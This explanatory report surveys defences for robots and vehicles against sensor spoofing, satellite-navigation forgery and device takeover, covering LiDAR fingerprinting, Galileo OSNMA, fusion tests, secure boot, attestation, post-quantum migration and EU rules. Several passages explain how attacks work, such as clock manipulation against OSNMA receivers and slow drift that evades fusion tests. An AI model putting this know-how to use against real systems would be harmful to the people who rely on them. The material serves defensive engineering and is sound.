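A LiDAR that reaches 200 metres with one pulse would reach about 141 metres with two and 100 metres with four.

The chip in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* still sends two pulses but also varies their relative strength. It is designed to accept an echo only if

|measured interval − sent interval| ≤ τ and |measured ratio − sent ratio| ≤ ε

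where the ratio is the strength of the first pulse divided by that of the second. Distance and dark surfaces weaken both pulses equally, so the ratio survives the trip. If a tenth of false pairs match the interval and a tenth of those also match the ratio, only one in a hundred passes.

The chip's 73 per cent protection rate comes from a test in which a flood erased a pedestrian 40 metres away. Without the defence, every measurement failed. The researchers applied the strength check afterwards to recorded indoor data, so the chip has not yet done this in real time. They also didn't test a relay attack, which returns the LiDAR's own pulses and would copy both the interval and the ratio.

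### Recovering the real echo

When an attacker floods a LiDAR with light, the real echo still reaches the sensor. The LiDAR loses this echo because it normally keeps only the strongest peak in each direction and discards the rest of the recorded light. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* presents PULSAR-Net, a neural network that recovers the echo from the full recording.

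PULSAR-Net identifies false pulses by using the simultaneous measurements that many newer LiDARs take in several directions. The attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so the same false pulses appear in all the receivers at the same moment. The real echoes differ between receivers because each laser hits a different spot. The network deletes the false pulses, and the sensor then picks the strongest remaining peak.

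The researchers trained the network on simulated attacks and tested it in the real world against one known flooding attack, which was not designed to defeat the network. With the best of three detectors, the network recovered 92 per cent of the hidden vehicles in static scenes and 73 per cent in driving scenes, at speeds of up to 30.5 km/h. Ordinary noise filters failed because they work on the point cloud, after the sensor has discarded the real echoes.

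The main drawback is the amount of data. A scan in 57,600 directions normally gives at most 57,600 points, but recording 800 time steps in each direction gives about 46 million values. PULSAR-Net processed almost 32 scans a second on a high-end graphics card. That is fast enough for a car, but the card probably uses too much power for a small delivery robot. A maker could save power by running PULSAR-Net only when a simpler program detects an attack.

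### Authenticated satellite signals

Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, lets receivers check that navigation data came from its satellites. This service, Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), became operational on 24 July 2025. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026), new trucks and buses registered in the EU since December 2025 must have a tachograph (a device that records driving time) that supports OSNMA. The European Space Agency says in *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026) that many existing receivers need only new software to use OSNMA.

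Galileo can't give every receiver the secret key that its satellites use, because anyone who extracted it could forge messages. It instead publishes each key after use. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*, set out the process. A satellite sends its navigation data, then a short tag computed from the data and a key that is still secret, and finally the key. The keys form a chain:

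Kᵢ = Hash(Kᵢ₊₁)

Galileo releases K₁ before K₂. A receiver can easily check K₂ by hashing it to get K₁, but reversing the hash to work out K₂ from K₁ is practically impossible. The data, tag and key arrive in successive 30-second blocks, so confirming new data can take about 90 seconds.

The receiver must also know roughly what time it is. Otherwise an attacker could wait for a key to become public, forge a message with it and pass the message off as new. Receivers therefore reject data if the time in the signal differs from their own clock by more than a set limit, typically 30 seconds.

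Wang, Zhang and colleagues made two commercial and two open-source receivers accept false positions as authentic by changing their clocks to match old signals. Some receivers are vulnerable because they get the time from an internet server without verifying its identity, or accept a poorly protected command that sets the clock. The attack didn't break the cryptography, and manufacturers can block it by protecting the time source.

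OSNMA authenticates a satellite's orbit and time data, but not the signal's travel time, which the receiver uses to calculate distance. An attacker can therefore capture real signals and rebroadcast them, a technique that ESA's *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway* (2026) lists as meaconing.

Galileo's Signal Authentication Service, which is still in testing, also protects the distance measurement by encrypting one of the signals. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* explains that a receiver downloads an encrypted copy of the expected signal, and OSNMA later supplies the key to decrypt it. An attacker can't generate the signal in advance, but a receiver might still accept the real signal if an attacker relays it quickly. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026) reports a live test on 16 September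 2026, in which receivers in Norway and the Netherlands found their positions using five satellites. Validation is due in 2027.

Neither service stops jamming. RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026) includes the abstract of a Finnish study that recorded real jamming in eastern Estonia. The receiver kept tracking the satellites, but less accurately, and OSNMA checks failed for some of them even though nobody was sending false signals.

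Authentication of satellite navigation data is fragile because it needs complete messages. A receiver assembles each block of tags and key data from 15 parts. If each part independently has a 95 per cent chance of arriving intact, all 15 arrive intact only 46 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁵). The maker must decide whether a robot should use data it cannot authenticate. Rejecting the data lets a jammer disable satellite navigation, while accepting them lets an attacker jam the authentication and then send a false position.

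### Varied radar signals

An attacker who has learned a radar's pattern of chirps can predict the next chirp. Randomly changing each chirp's starting frequency makes this much harder, and a false chirp at the wrong frequency mostly falls outside the range that the receiver processes. *Analysis of Proactive Uncoordinated Techniques to Mitigate Interference in FMCW Automotive Radars* (2026) studies this method as a remedy for accidental interference between cars, not as a defence against attacks.

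Frequency hopping needs spare spectrum, which the radar could otherwise use for precision:

smallest gap the radar can resolve = speed of light / (2 × chirp bandwidth)

A radar chirp that covers 150 MHz can separate objects 1 metre apart, and one that covers 1,500 MHz can separate objects 10 centimetres apart. In a band 1,500 MHz wide, a radar can switch the narrower chirp between ten non-overlapping frequency ranges, but the wider chirp fills the whole band and leaves no room to change frequency.

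Frequency hopping also can't stop a device that alters and returns the radar's own signal, because the returned signal changes frequency whenever the radar does. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) describes such devices, including one that deceived commercial car radars at more than 100 metres.

### Quieter motion sensors

Foam, a sealed case or soft mounts can reduce the sound that reaches an IMU. A reduction of 20 decibels cuts the sound pressure to a tenth. In open air, pressure is inversely proportional to distance, so an attack that worked from 7.8 metres would then work only from within 0.78 metres, unless the attacker used ten times the pressure. This is an estimate, because insulation blocks some frequencies better than others, and a maker would have to test the complete machine. Insulation also traps heat and adds weight. Soft mounts delay the sensor's response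 to real movements, which matters in a drone that corrects its balance 400 times a second.

Irregular sampling is another defence because it disrupts the aliasing that Trippel, Weisse and colleagues used to control accelerometers with sound. If the sensor varies its sampling times enough, a fast tone looks like random noise instead of a slow movement. Averaging can then remove most of that noise, but it makes the sensor respond more slowly.

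### Random silences

A sensor that transmits can detect some attacks by occasionally staying silent. In challenge-response sensing, it stops transmitting at random moments, and any echo that arrives during the silence must come from another source. If a LiDAR skips 1 per cent of its pulses and an attacker fires 200 false pulses ahead of time, the chance that at least one coincides with a skipped pulse is

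1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 87 per cent

The LiDAR loses 1 per cent of its points, and another car's LiDAR could cause a false alarm.

*Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016) presents a defence called PyCRA. In its case studies, PyCRA detected attacks on magnetic encoders, which measure rotation, and eavesdropping on radio identification tags. The case studies did not include a LiDAR.

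*Sampling Race* (Shin, Son and colleagues, 2016) showed how to bypass PyCRA. A digital sensor takes readings at intervals, so an attacker who notices quickly enough that the sensor has gone silent can stop before the next reading. The sensor must also wait for its own last echoes, which take up to a microsecond in a LiDAR with a range of 150 metres. Shin and colleagues concluded that there was then no robust, general defence against spoofing such sensors. Random silences can still expose a continuous flood or an attacker who reacts too slowly.

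### Sensor fusion as a test

Sensor fusion offers better protection if the software checks that a measurement is plausible before using it. A common test compares the measured position with the one that the software predicted from the machine's earlier movement:

score = ((measured position − predicted position) / expected error)²

The software ignores a measurement if its score exceeds a threshold. With an expected error of 0.5 metres and a threshold of 3.84, a sudden jump of 2 metres scores 16, so the software rejects it. A drift of 0.3 metres per step scores only 0.36, so the software accepts it. If each prediction starts from the last false position, ten such steps move the estimate by 3 metres without the software rejecting any of the measurements.

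A threshold of 3.84 also rejects 5 per cent of genuine measurements, if their errors follow a normal distribution. At ten measurements a second, that is one false alarm every two seconds. Skipping those readings does little harm, but a robot that stopped at every false alarm would be useless. A threshold of 10.83 cuts false alarms to one in 1,000 measurements, but lets through jumps of up to 1.65 metres instead of 0.98.

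Averaging several gaps helps detect a slow drift. If random errors are independent, they tend to cancel out while the drift remains, so the score for an average of n equal gaps is n times the score for one. A drift of 0.3 metres per step crosses the 3.84 threshold after 11 steps, when the estimate is 3.3 metres off. A drift of 0.1 metres per step takes about 96 steps, by which time the estimate is 9.6 metres off. An attacker who shifts the estimate more slowly can therefore cause a larger error before being detected, unless the software also checks something the attacker can't shift, such as a map.

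Learned anomaly detectors have a similar weakness. Fang and colleagues point out that they accept any sensor data that describe a possible journey, even if the machine is on a different one. Their defence adds a program that predicts each sensor's next reading from earlier data that passed the checks. Against attackers who didn't know about it, this defence worked almost as well as knowing which sensors to ignore. Further checks for attackers who did know limited the worst-case damage but slightly reduced accuracy when there was no attack.

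After rejecting a sensor, the machine needs something else to navigate by. Nagata and colleagues, whose program switches from LiDAR to motion sensors, found its settings difficult to choose for an unfamiliar route. Motion sensors also can't replace the LiDAR for long. If a constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared affects the measured acceleration, the position error after t seconds is

½ × 0.01 × t²

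which is 0.5 metres after 10 seconds but 18 metres after a minute.

### Checks over time, space and physics

Software can also check whether a detected object behaves like a solid one. A real car blocks LiDAR pulses and leaves an empty shadow behind it. For a sensor at height H and an object of height h at distance d, the shadow on flat ground ends at

d × H / (H − h)

If a LiDAR is 2 metres above the road, a real object 1.5 metres tall and 10 metres away should cast a shadow that ends 40 metres from the sensor. LiDAR points on the road inside that shadow suggest that the object is fake. Other checks flag objects that appear from nowhere, move impossibly fast or are missing from the camera image.

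Comparing sensors works best if they rarely disagree by accident. In an attack by Yahia and colleagues, mirrors created a LiDAR object that did not appear in the camera image. Shop windows and polished cars can cause the same mismatch without an attacker, so a strict comparison would cause frequent false alarms. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe another attack, SLAP, which projects a misleading image in short bursts to avoid anomaly detectors.

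A neural network given several scans or an extra camera won't necessarily make these comparisons. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) simulated LiDAR attacks on recorded drives and tested nine detection models. The table shows how often the densest stationary ghost car and a 60-degree-wide removal attack fooled four of the models.

| Model | Input | Detected the ghost car | Missed the real vehicle |
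|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | One LiDAR scan | 32% | 77% |
| LoGoNet | One LiDAR scan and camera images | 37% | 68% |
| MSF-8f | Eight LiDAR scans | 54% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 LiDAR scans | 50% | 50% |

Among the nine models, those that better resisted removal attacks tended to accept more ghosts. A removal attack 20 degrees wide erased every point in its sector, while the 60-degree attack erased 90 per cent. The narrower attack hid the target from each model at least 94 per cent of the time. Raising the confidence needed for a detection wouldn't filter out all the ghosts, because in most tests at least a fifth of them scored above 0.7 out of 1.

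The models that used several scans relied mostly on the latest one. In one removal test, PTT's failure rate fell from about 85 to 10 per cent as soon as a clean scan arrived, although its other 31 scans were still false. Such a model recovers quickly after an attack, but a new attack also takes effect quickly.

### Robust training

Ordinary training methods may help explain why stronger models accept more ghosts. Developers often copy vehicles from one LiDAR scan and paste them into another to create more training examples. The pasted vehicles can break the rules of shadow and visibility, so the model may learn to accept objects that a real scan couldn't contain.

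Zhang, Panse and colleagues tested another possible cause, the way models use memory, by adding a module that predicts which parts of the scene should be occupied. The module cut the success rate of the 60-degree removal attack from 86.8 to 82.3 per cent, but made ghost attacks more successful in five of six tests. This suggests that the training method is the cause, but the evidence is indirect because the experiment changed the model's memory and not its training data.

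Adversarial training adds attacks to the training process on purpose:

minimise over model weights: the average over examples of (the largest error that any allowed change can cause)

In adversarial training, a program searches an allowed set of changes to each training example for the most damaging one, and the model learns to give the right answer despite it. If the search takes ten steps, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation. The model often becomes less accurate on normal data and may gain little protection against attacks outside the allowed set. For example, training a camera model to ignore stickers does not prepare a LiDAR model for laser pulses.

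### What a certificate guarantees

A certified defence proves that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer. Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of an image, gives the limit

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the strength of the noise, p is a lower bound on the winning answer's share of the vote and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. R limits the square root of the sum of all the squared pixel changes. With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16.

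If the change is spread evenly over a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, that limit allows each value to change by only 0.003, less than one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Turning a 20 × 20 patch from black to white is a change of √1,200, or about 35, so the certificate doesn't cover even a small sticker. Certifying an image with 1,000 copies takes 10 seconds if the model processes them one after another at 10 milliseconds each.

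Other certificates cover patches directly. In one design, the model classifies many overlapping vertical strips of the image separately, and the strips vote. A patch w columns wide touches at most w + s − 1 strips of width s, and each of those can switch its vote from the winner to the runner-up. The answer is therefore safe if

winner's votes − runner-up's votes > 2(w + s − 1)

With 200 strips, each 20 columns wide, a patch 30 columns wide can affect 49 of them, so the winner needs a lead of more than 98 votes. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker prints, but the patch can appear wider than assumed when the robot drives closer to it. Accuracy also falls because each strip contains less information than the whole image.

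Both certificates guarantee that the answer will stay the same, but not that it was right. They also apply only to the perception model, so they don't establish that the machine will brake in time.

### Comparing the defences

A slow delivery robot can safely brake when its sensors disagree, so random LiDAR timing and a fusion test are probably the best first steps. Neither restores a flooded LiDAR's view. Defences that recover the real measurement are more worthwhile for a fast car.

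| Defence | What it stops | What defeats it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random LiDAR timing | Planned false points | Floods of pulses | Little |
| Pulse fingerprinting | Slower floods | Faster floods, relays | Extra pulses, so more power or less range |
| Random pulse strength | Most false pairs in one indoor test | Probably relays | New chip and laser control |
| Full-waveform recovery | Much of the effect of a flood | Unknown for attacks designed against it | Raw data and a fast processor |
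| OSNMA | Forged navigation data | Jamming, rebroadcast signals, a false clock | Often only software, plus a delay |
| Galileo signal authentication | Ranging signals forged in advance | Jamming, possibly fast relays | Downloads, a delay and a suitable receiver |
| Radar frequency hopping | Predicted chirps | Devices that return the radar's own signal | Spectrum or precision |
| Acoustic isolation | Weaker or more distant sound | Louder or closer sound | Weight, heat, slower response |
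| Random silences | Floods and false signals sent in advance | Attackers who react quickly | Some lost measurements |
| Statistical fusion test | Sudden jumps | Slow drift | Little computation, some false alarms |
| Time, space and physics checks | Implausible objects | Mirrors, short bursts, plausible false data | Computation and false alarms |
| Adversarial training | Attacks like those in training | Other kinds of attack | Longer training, often lower accuracy |
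| Certified perception | Every change within a stated limit | Changes beyond the limit | Many model runs, lower accuracy |

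## How are devices and their links hardened, and what do the rules require?

A delivery robot with excellent sensor checks is still dangerous if an intruder controls the computer that runs them. Most known robot takeovers exploited ordinary mistakes that engineers already knew how to fix. Each fix prevents a particular kind of failure, so a maker needs several.

### A separate key for every device

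A device proves its identity with a secret key. If every robot holds the same key, someone who takes one apart can impersonate them all, which made UniPwn possible. To avoid this, the maker can have each robot's chip generate its own pair of keys in the factory. The private key stays in a protected part of the chip, and the maker records the matching public key. An attacker who extracts a private key can impersonate only that robot, and the maker can block the key.

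Some makers instead calculate each key from a master secret:

device key = F(master secret, serial number)

Deriving every device's key from one master secret is simpler because the maker doesn't have to store a separate key for each device, but anyone who steals the master secret can calculate all the keys.

The keys must also be unpredictable. OffSeq's *Semtech AOS trusts root certificates* (2026) describes a critical flaw in the software of Semtech's AirLink routers. The routers trusted certificates from eight authorities whose private keys came from a poor source of randomness, and anyone who worked out one of those keys could issue certificates that the routers would accept. If a generator of 128-bit keys can produce only 2³² different ones, a computer that tests a million keys a second could try them all in 72 minutes, whereas testing all 2¹²⁸ possible keys would take about 10²⁵ years.

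A robot whose LiDAR has been spoofed will sign false distances, because a valid signature doesn't make a reading true. The same applies to the data that vehicles share.

### Secure boot and signed updates

Secure boot stops a device from starting software that its maker didn't sign. A small program in the chip's permanent memory checks the first piece of software, which checks the next, and so on up to the operating system. At each step, the device applies the same rule:

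run the next program only if its signature matches the maker's public key

A signature check would have stopped the altered webcam firmware in BadCam. The same check applies to updates before the device installs them. With public-key signatures, the device holds only the key for checking, so an attacker who takes it apart can't get the key needed to sign firmware. Unitree's update protection failed because outsiders could recover its key material.

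A signature doesn't expire when someone finds a flaw in the software. An attacker could therefore reinstall an old, genuinely signed version with a known hole. Makers prevent this with a version counter that only goes up:

install an update only if its version number ≥ the stored counter

The drawback is that a robot can't return to the previous version if a new one is faulty. Many devices therefore keep two copies of their software and raise the counter only after the new copy has run properly for a while.

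Secure boot checks software only before it runs. In UniBLEed, the attacker overwrote part of a running program's memory, so a check at start-up would have found nothing wrong. Bulusu also describes attacks that disturb a chip's voltage or clock so that it skips an instruction, which can bypass a safety check. These attacks usually require access to the hardware.

The software that performs the check can have flaws too. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that AI models at the two companies independently found one in EDK II, open-source code that many makers use in the firmware that starts a computer. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026), the flaw is in the part that loads an operating system over a network, and Google's researchers used it to get past Secure Boot in laboratory tests.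 The risk is mainly to servers that load their operating system this way, which could include the server that runs a robot's model.

Google's system found the flaw in May 2026 and Anthropic's in early September. The developers added a fix to the shared code on 15 October, but each hardware maker then had to build it into its own firmware. HPE's first corrected versions are dated 11 November, 27 days later, and server owners still had to install them. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use.

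A signed update can also be deliberately harmful. Hatami and colleagues describe an update to a tool server, a program that gives AI models access to outside services. The update made the server secretly copy every email it handled to an attacker. A signature would only have confirmed who released the update.

### Attestation and the flaw in Caliptra

Secure boot protects the device from unsigned software, but the maker's cloud can't see whether the check took place. Attestation gives the cloud evidence. As the device starts, the chip combines a fingerprint (a hash) of each program with the record so far:

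new record = Hash(old record, Hash(next program))

Changing any program, or the order in which the programs start, changes the final record. The cloud sends the robot a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the record so that an attacker can't replay an old report. If the record doesn't match an approved version, the cloud can refuse to assign the robot deliveries.

The maker has to keep the list of approved versions up to date, or the cloud will reject robots that haven't been compromised. A matching record shows only which software started, so it may not reveal an intruder who breaks into a program that is already running.

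Secure boot and attestation depend on a root of trust, the part of a chip that every other check relies on. Caliptra is a root of trust for chips in data-centre servers. It checks that software is intact, authorises firmware updates and gives the chip an identity, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023).

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports a flaw that Claude found in Caliptra, a root of trust. Antipov's *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (2026) explains that an attacker could replace the firmware after Caliptra had checked it but before the chip loaded it. The signature check worked correctly, but the chip could then run different firmware. The usual remedy is to copy the firmware to memory that nothing else can change, then check and run that copy. Caliptra's developers have fixed the flaw. Makers can't always fix a root of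 trust, because they can't rewrite a chip's permanent memory after they sell the chip.

Automated testing often misses such flaws because nothing crashes. Fuzzing, a common method, feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and watches for failures. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's test on 21 known flaws, when researchers told the model which rule each program was supposed to follow, fuzzing found one flaw, while the model found all 21 by reasoning through whether the code obeyed the rule. Without being told the rule, the model found eight this way. Developers of a root of trust could therefore help reviewers by writing down rules such as "the chip runs exactly the bytes it checked". However, the 21 flaws came from database, compression and image software, so the success rates may differ for chips.

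Attestation can also fail if someone forges the report, which the TEE.fail attack made possible. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that another attack, Mior, lets a dishonest cloud operator forge attestation reports for AMD's protected virtual machines.

### Set-up and cloud permissions

A robot needs a way to recognise its owner during set-up. It can, for example, accept a new phone only for a few minutes after someone presses a button on the robot, and only if the user enters a code printed inside the lid. The phone and the robot can prove to each other that they know the code without sending it, so an eavesdropper can't record the exchange and test guesses later. With a six-digit code and a lock after five wrong attempts, a guesser has a 5 in 1,000,000 chance of finding the code.

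Requiring someone to press a button and read a code would have kept a passer-by out of the set-up programs that UniPwn and UniBLEed exploited. The flaws would have remained, so anyone who could do both, such as a hotel guest alone with a delivery robot in a corridor, could still have used them. This is a reason to put the button behind a locked panel.

The cloud then has to limit what each robot and phone may do. The Shark service skipped the ownership check, but ownership alone is still a broad permission. A stricter rule is

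allow a request = genuine identity AND rights over this device AND permission for this action AND unexpired credential

Hatami and colleagues recommend narrow permissions and short-lived credentials. A delivery robot could report its position and fetch its next order, but not read another robot's camera or change its own software. If its credential lasts an hour, a thief who copies only the credential has at most an hour to use it. But the robot must be online to renew the credential, so a long network failure could lock out a legitimate robot. These measures don't help if someone steals the password of an operator who is authorized to control the whole fleet.

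### Robot middleware and the cost of securing it

DDS's optional security features would have stopped strangers on the network from sending programs to the Go2. They give each program a certificate and a signed list of topics that it may publish or read. The programs authenticate one another when they connect, then encrypt or sign their messages. For example, the camera program could publish images, but the other programs would reject a motor command from it.

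The extra data matter most for small messages. Suppose that protection adds 60 bytes to each one. A 60-byte motor command doubles in size, while a camera image of one million bytes grows by 0.006 per cent. Delay depends on how many programs a command passes through:

added delay = number of messages in the chain × time to protect and check one message

If that time is 0.05 milliseconds and three messages link the sensor to the motors, the delay is 0.15 milliseconds. A drone that corrects its balance 400 times a second has 2.5 milliseconds for each correction, so the delay would take up 6 per cent of that. These figures are illustrative, and the actual delay depends on the processor, the message sizes and the network.

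A maker should measure the longest delays as well as the average. Bulusu points out that a controller that is provably stable at its intended speed may become unstable when a task on the same computer overruns. Hatami and colleagues cite a protective relay in an electricity grid that works on a 4-millisecond cycle, which rules out any slow check inside the loop.

Starting up also takes longer. If every program authenticates every other, n programs need

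n(n − 1) / 2

exchanges, which is 45 for 10 programs and 1,225 for 50. Grouping several programs under one certificate reduces the number but gives each program in the group the permissions of all the others.

Makers probably leave these features off more because of the work involved than because of the processing time. ROS 2, a popular open-source framework for robots, normally runs over DDS with them off. A developer who turns them on has to issue certificates, write a permission list for each program and revise it whenever they add a topic. A mistake in a list can look like a fault in the robot, and an expired certificate can stop a working robot. Encryption also makes it harder to inspect messages when debugging. In a laboratory, where the network seems safe and the software changes every day, the work brings little obvious benefit. The laboratory settings become a security risk when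 a maker sells the robot without changing them.

### Separate networks and a safe state

A robot's chatbot, cameras and guest Wi-Fi don't need direct access to its motors. The maker can put them on separate networks, with a gateway that lets through only a few kinds of message. The G1's chatbot flaw would have been less useful to an attacker if the chatbot had run on a computer that could send only short pieces of text to the rest of the robot. But a gateway can still let through harmful messages of the kinds it allows. If the chatbot is allowed to set destinations, for example, an attacker who controls it can send the robot to the wrong place.

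The motor controller also needs to do something sensible when commands stop arriving. A watchdog is a timer that each fresh, valid command resets. If the timer runs out, the controller brakes by itself. The robot then travels

stopping distance = speed × timeout + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

before it halts. At 1.5 metres a second, with a timeout of half a second and a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, this comes to 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5 metres. A shorter timeout shortens the distance but causes more false stops on a poor connection. Each command needs a counter and a cryptographic check, because otherwise an attacker could keep resetting the timer by replaying an old command.

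The robot also needs an intermediate state in case the link fails halfway over a crossing. In this state, it ignores new commands, slows down and heads for the kerb. Bulusu lists a related design, Simplex, among the standard defences. In Simplex, a simple controller that engineers can verify takes over when a more capable one behaves badly. But the simple controller may make the same mistake if both rely on the same spoofed LiDAR data.

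The table applies the nine measures to the delivery robot.

| Earlier failure | Measure on the delivery robot | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| One Bluetooth key for all Unitree robots | A separate random key in each chip | Extracting one robot's key; signing false readings |
| Webcams that accepted altered firmware | Secure boot | Exploiting flaws in signed software |
| Recoverable key material for Unitree updates | Public-key signatures and a version counter | A harmful update from the maker or its supplier |
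| A relay or server with altered software | Attestation before it receives data | Forged reports, or a break-in after start-up |
| Set-up messages from any nearby phone | A button, a printed code and a time limit | Set-up by someone alone with the robot |
| A Shark certificate that worked on other vacuums | Ownership checks and short-lived credentials | Misuse of an operator's account |
| Programs from anyone on the Go2's network | Authenticated middleware | False messages from a hijacked program |
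| The Vision 60's open panel on its Wi-Fi | A separate control network, plus a login | Harmful messages of a permitted kind |
| Waymo cars waiting for human helpers | Getting to a safe place without the link | Delays caused by jamming |

Bulusu classifies faults by their origin, the layer where they appear and their effect, and uses this scheme to show why no single defence is enough. For example, a monitor that protects firmware does not protect against a false physical signal, so a robot's LiDAR still needs its own defences.

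### Why the cryptography must be replaceable

All these keys and signatures depend on mathematical problems that nobody can solve quickly. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that each company's researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography during tests of unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so correcting programming mistakes won't remove them. The companies consider them no immediate threat to the public and say that NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers, don't have them.

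The statement doesn't name the affected algorithms, so a robot maker can't tell whether its own are among them. US government notices also leave the urgency unclear. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", while a statement by three federal bodies on the same day found no immediate and widespread threat. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, which strongly suggests that others shouldn't wait for the details.

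A robot sold in 2026 may still be at work in 2036, and its secure boot may depend on a signature method fixed in permanent memory. If someone breaks that method, they can sign their own firmware, and every robot that uses the method will accept it. A cloud company can replace the cryptography on its servers in an update, but the robot's maker can't fix the problem that way, because the check in permanent memory will go on accepting forged signatures.

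Makers can avoid this problem by designing devices so that the signature method can be replaced. The chip can hold a second public key for a different method, with a way to switch off the first permanently. It also needs spare memory, because post-quantum signatures are larger. A signature made with a common elliptic-curve method takes 64 bytes, while the smallest version of ML-DSA, one of NIST's new standards, takes 2,420. The difference hardly matters in a software update of many megabytes, but it would in a motor command sent 400 times a second. However, robots normally use signatures only to agree on a key and then protect each message with a much shorter code.

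Newer methods can fail as well. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature method built to resist quantum computers. No product in use depended on it. A careful maker might therefore require two signatures of different kinds on each update:

accept an update only if the old signature AND the new signature are valid

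An attacker then has to break both methods. The price is more data, a longer check and two sets of keys to look after.

When devices can switch methods, an attacker may try to make two of them fall back on the older one. Devices therefore have to refuse a retired method even when the other side offers nothing else, so a robot that missed its updates may lose its connection.

Secrecy is a more urgent matter than signatures in one respect. A forged signature is useful only while some device still accepts it, but an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and read it once the encryption fails. Replacement comes too late if

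years the data must stay secret + years needed to replace the encryption > years until someone can break it

A hospital's floor plan may stay sensitive for 10 years. If replacing the encryption takes three years, the current encryption has to stay secure for 13.

### What the rules require

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the broadest of the laws that apply to these machines. It covers hardware and software that connect to a network or another device, and any cloud service from the maker that the product needs to work, so it would cover the missing ownership checks at Unitree and SharkNinja as well as faults inside the robots. It excludes medical devices, certified aircraft equipment, products developed exclusively for defence, and cars that have their own approval system.

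The act, as adopted in 2024, has required makers since 11 September 2026 to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most of its other duties start on 11 December 2027, when makers may no longer sell products with known exploitable flaws. They must also ship products with secure settings, control access to them, protect their data and commands, and normally provide security updates for at least five years. If a delivery robot works for ten years, its maker could have no duty to replace broken cryptography during the last five. The largest fines are €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

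The EU's security rules for radio equipment came first, taking effect on 1 August 2025. They require devices that can connect to the internet by radio to avoid harming networks. Devices that handle personal data or money must also protect that data or money. The rules apply to a delivery robot's Wi-Fi and Bluetooth and are directly relevant to shared passwords and open set-up channels, but they don't require satellite receivers to detect false positions.

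UN Regulation 155 covers cars, vans, lorries and buses in the countries that apply it, which don't include the United States. In the EU, it has applied to new types of vehicle since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. A manufacturer has to show an approval authority that it manages security risks from design to the end of a vehicle's life, and that it has assessed and tested each vehicle type. The regulation's list of threats includes false GNSS messages and interference with sensors, so manufacturers have to consider sensor deception. But it sets no standard test with lasers or loudspeakers and no maximum failure rate, and it doesn't cover small pavement robots.

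The EU's Machinery Regulation may fill part of that gap when it starts to apply on 20 January 2027. Where the risks warrant it, the regulation requires control systems to withstand foreseeable malicious attempts by outsiders to create a dangerous situation. The requirement isn't limited to attacks over networks, so it could cover a forged LiDAR echo. Whether it does in practice will depend on which attacks inspectors and the people who write technical standards consider foreseeable.

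For factories, power stations and other industrial sites, the main official advice on AI is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and partners in several other countries published in December 2025. The guidance is not legally binding. It advises operators to keep people responsible for decisions, plan for the AI failing, and send data out to an AI system instead of giving that system permanent access to the control network. It also advises against letting language models make safety decisions. It mostly covers data, models and networks, and gives no test for a physically deceived sensor.

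| Rule | Binding dates | Networks and software | Physical sensor deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting from September 2026, most duties from December 2027 | Yes | Not named; a maker's risk assessment might include it |
| Radio-equipment rules | August 2025 | Yes, for connected radio devices | No |
| UN Regulation 155 | July 2022 for new types, July 2024 for all new vehicles (EU) | Yes | Named as a threat, without a set test |
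| Machinery Regulation | January 2027 | Yes, where safety depends on them | Possibly, through its wording on malicious attempts |
| Guidance on AI in industrial control | None | Yes | Little |

### What makers and critics expect

When the European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in 2022, it estimated that complying would cost up to €29 billion, about 2 per cent of a market worth €1,485 billion. It expected companies to save between €180 billion and €290 billion a year from fewer incidents. The savings are much harder to estimate than the costs because they depend on how many attacks the act will prevent, which nobody can measure before the main duties begin.

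Companies also differ widely around the 2 per cent average. If testing and paperwork for one model of robot cost €100,000, a maker that sells 100,000 of them would pay €1 per robot, while a start-up that sells 100 would pay €1,000. Large companies objected too. In November 2023, Siemens, Ericsson, Schneider Electric and others warned that a shortage of independent assessors could delay products and disrupt supply chains. The act lets makers assess most ordinary products themselves, probably including delivery robots. This keeps the cost down, but a company that overlooked a missing login may then certify the robot itself.

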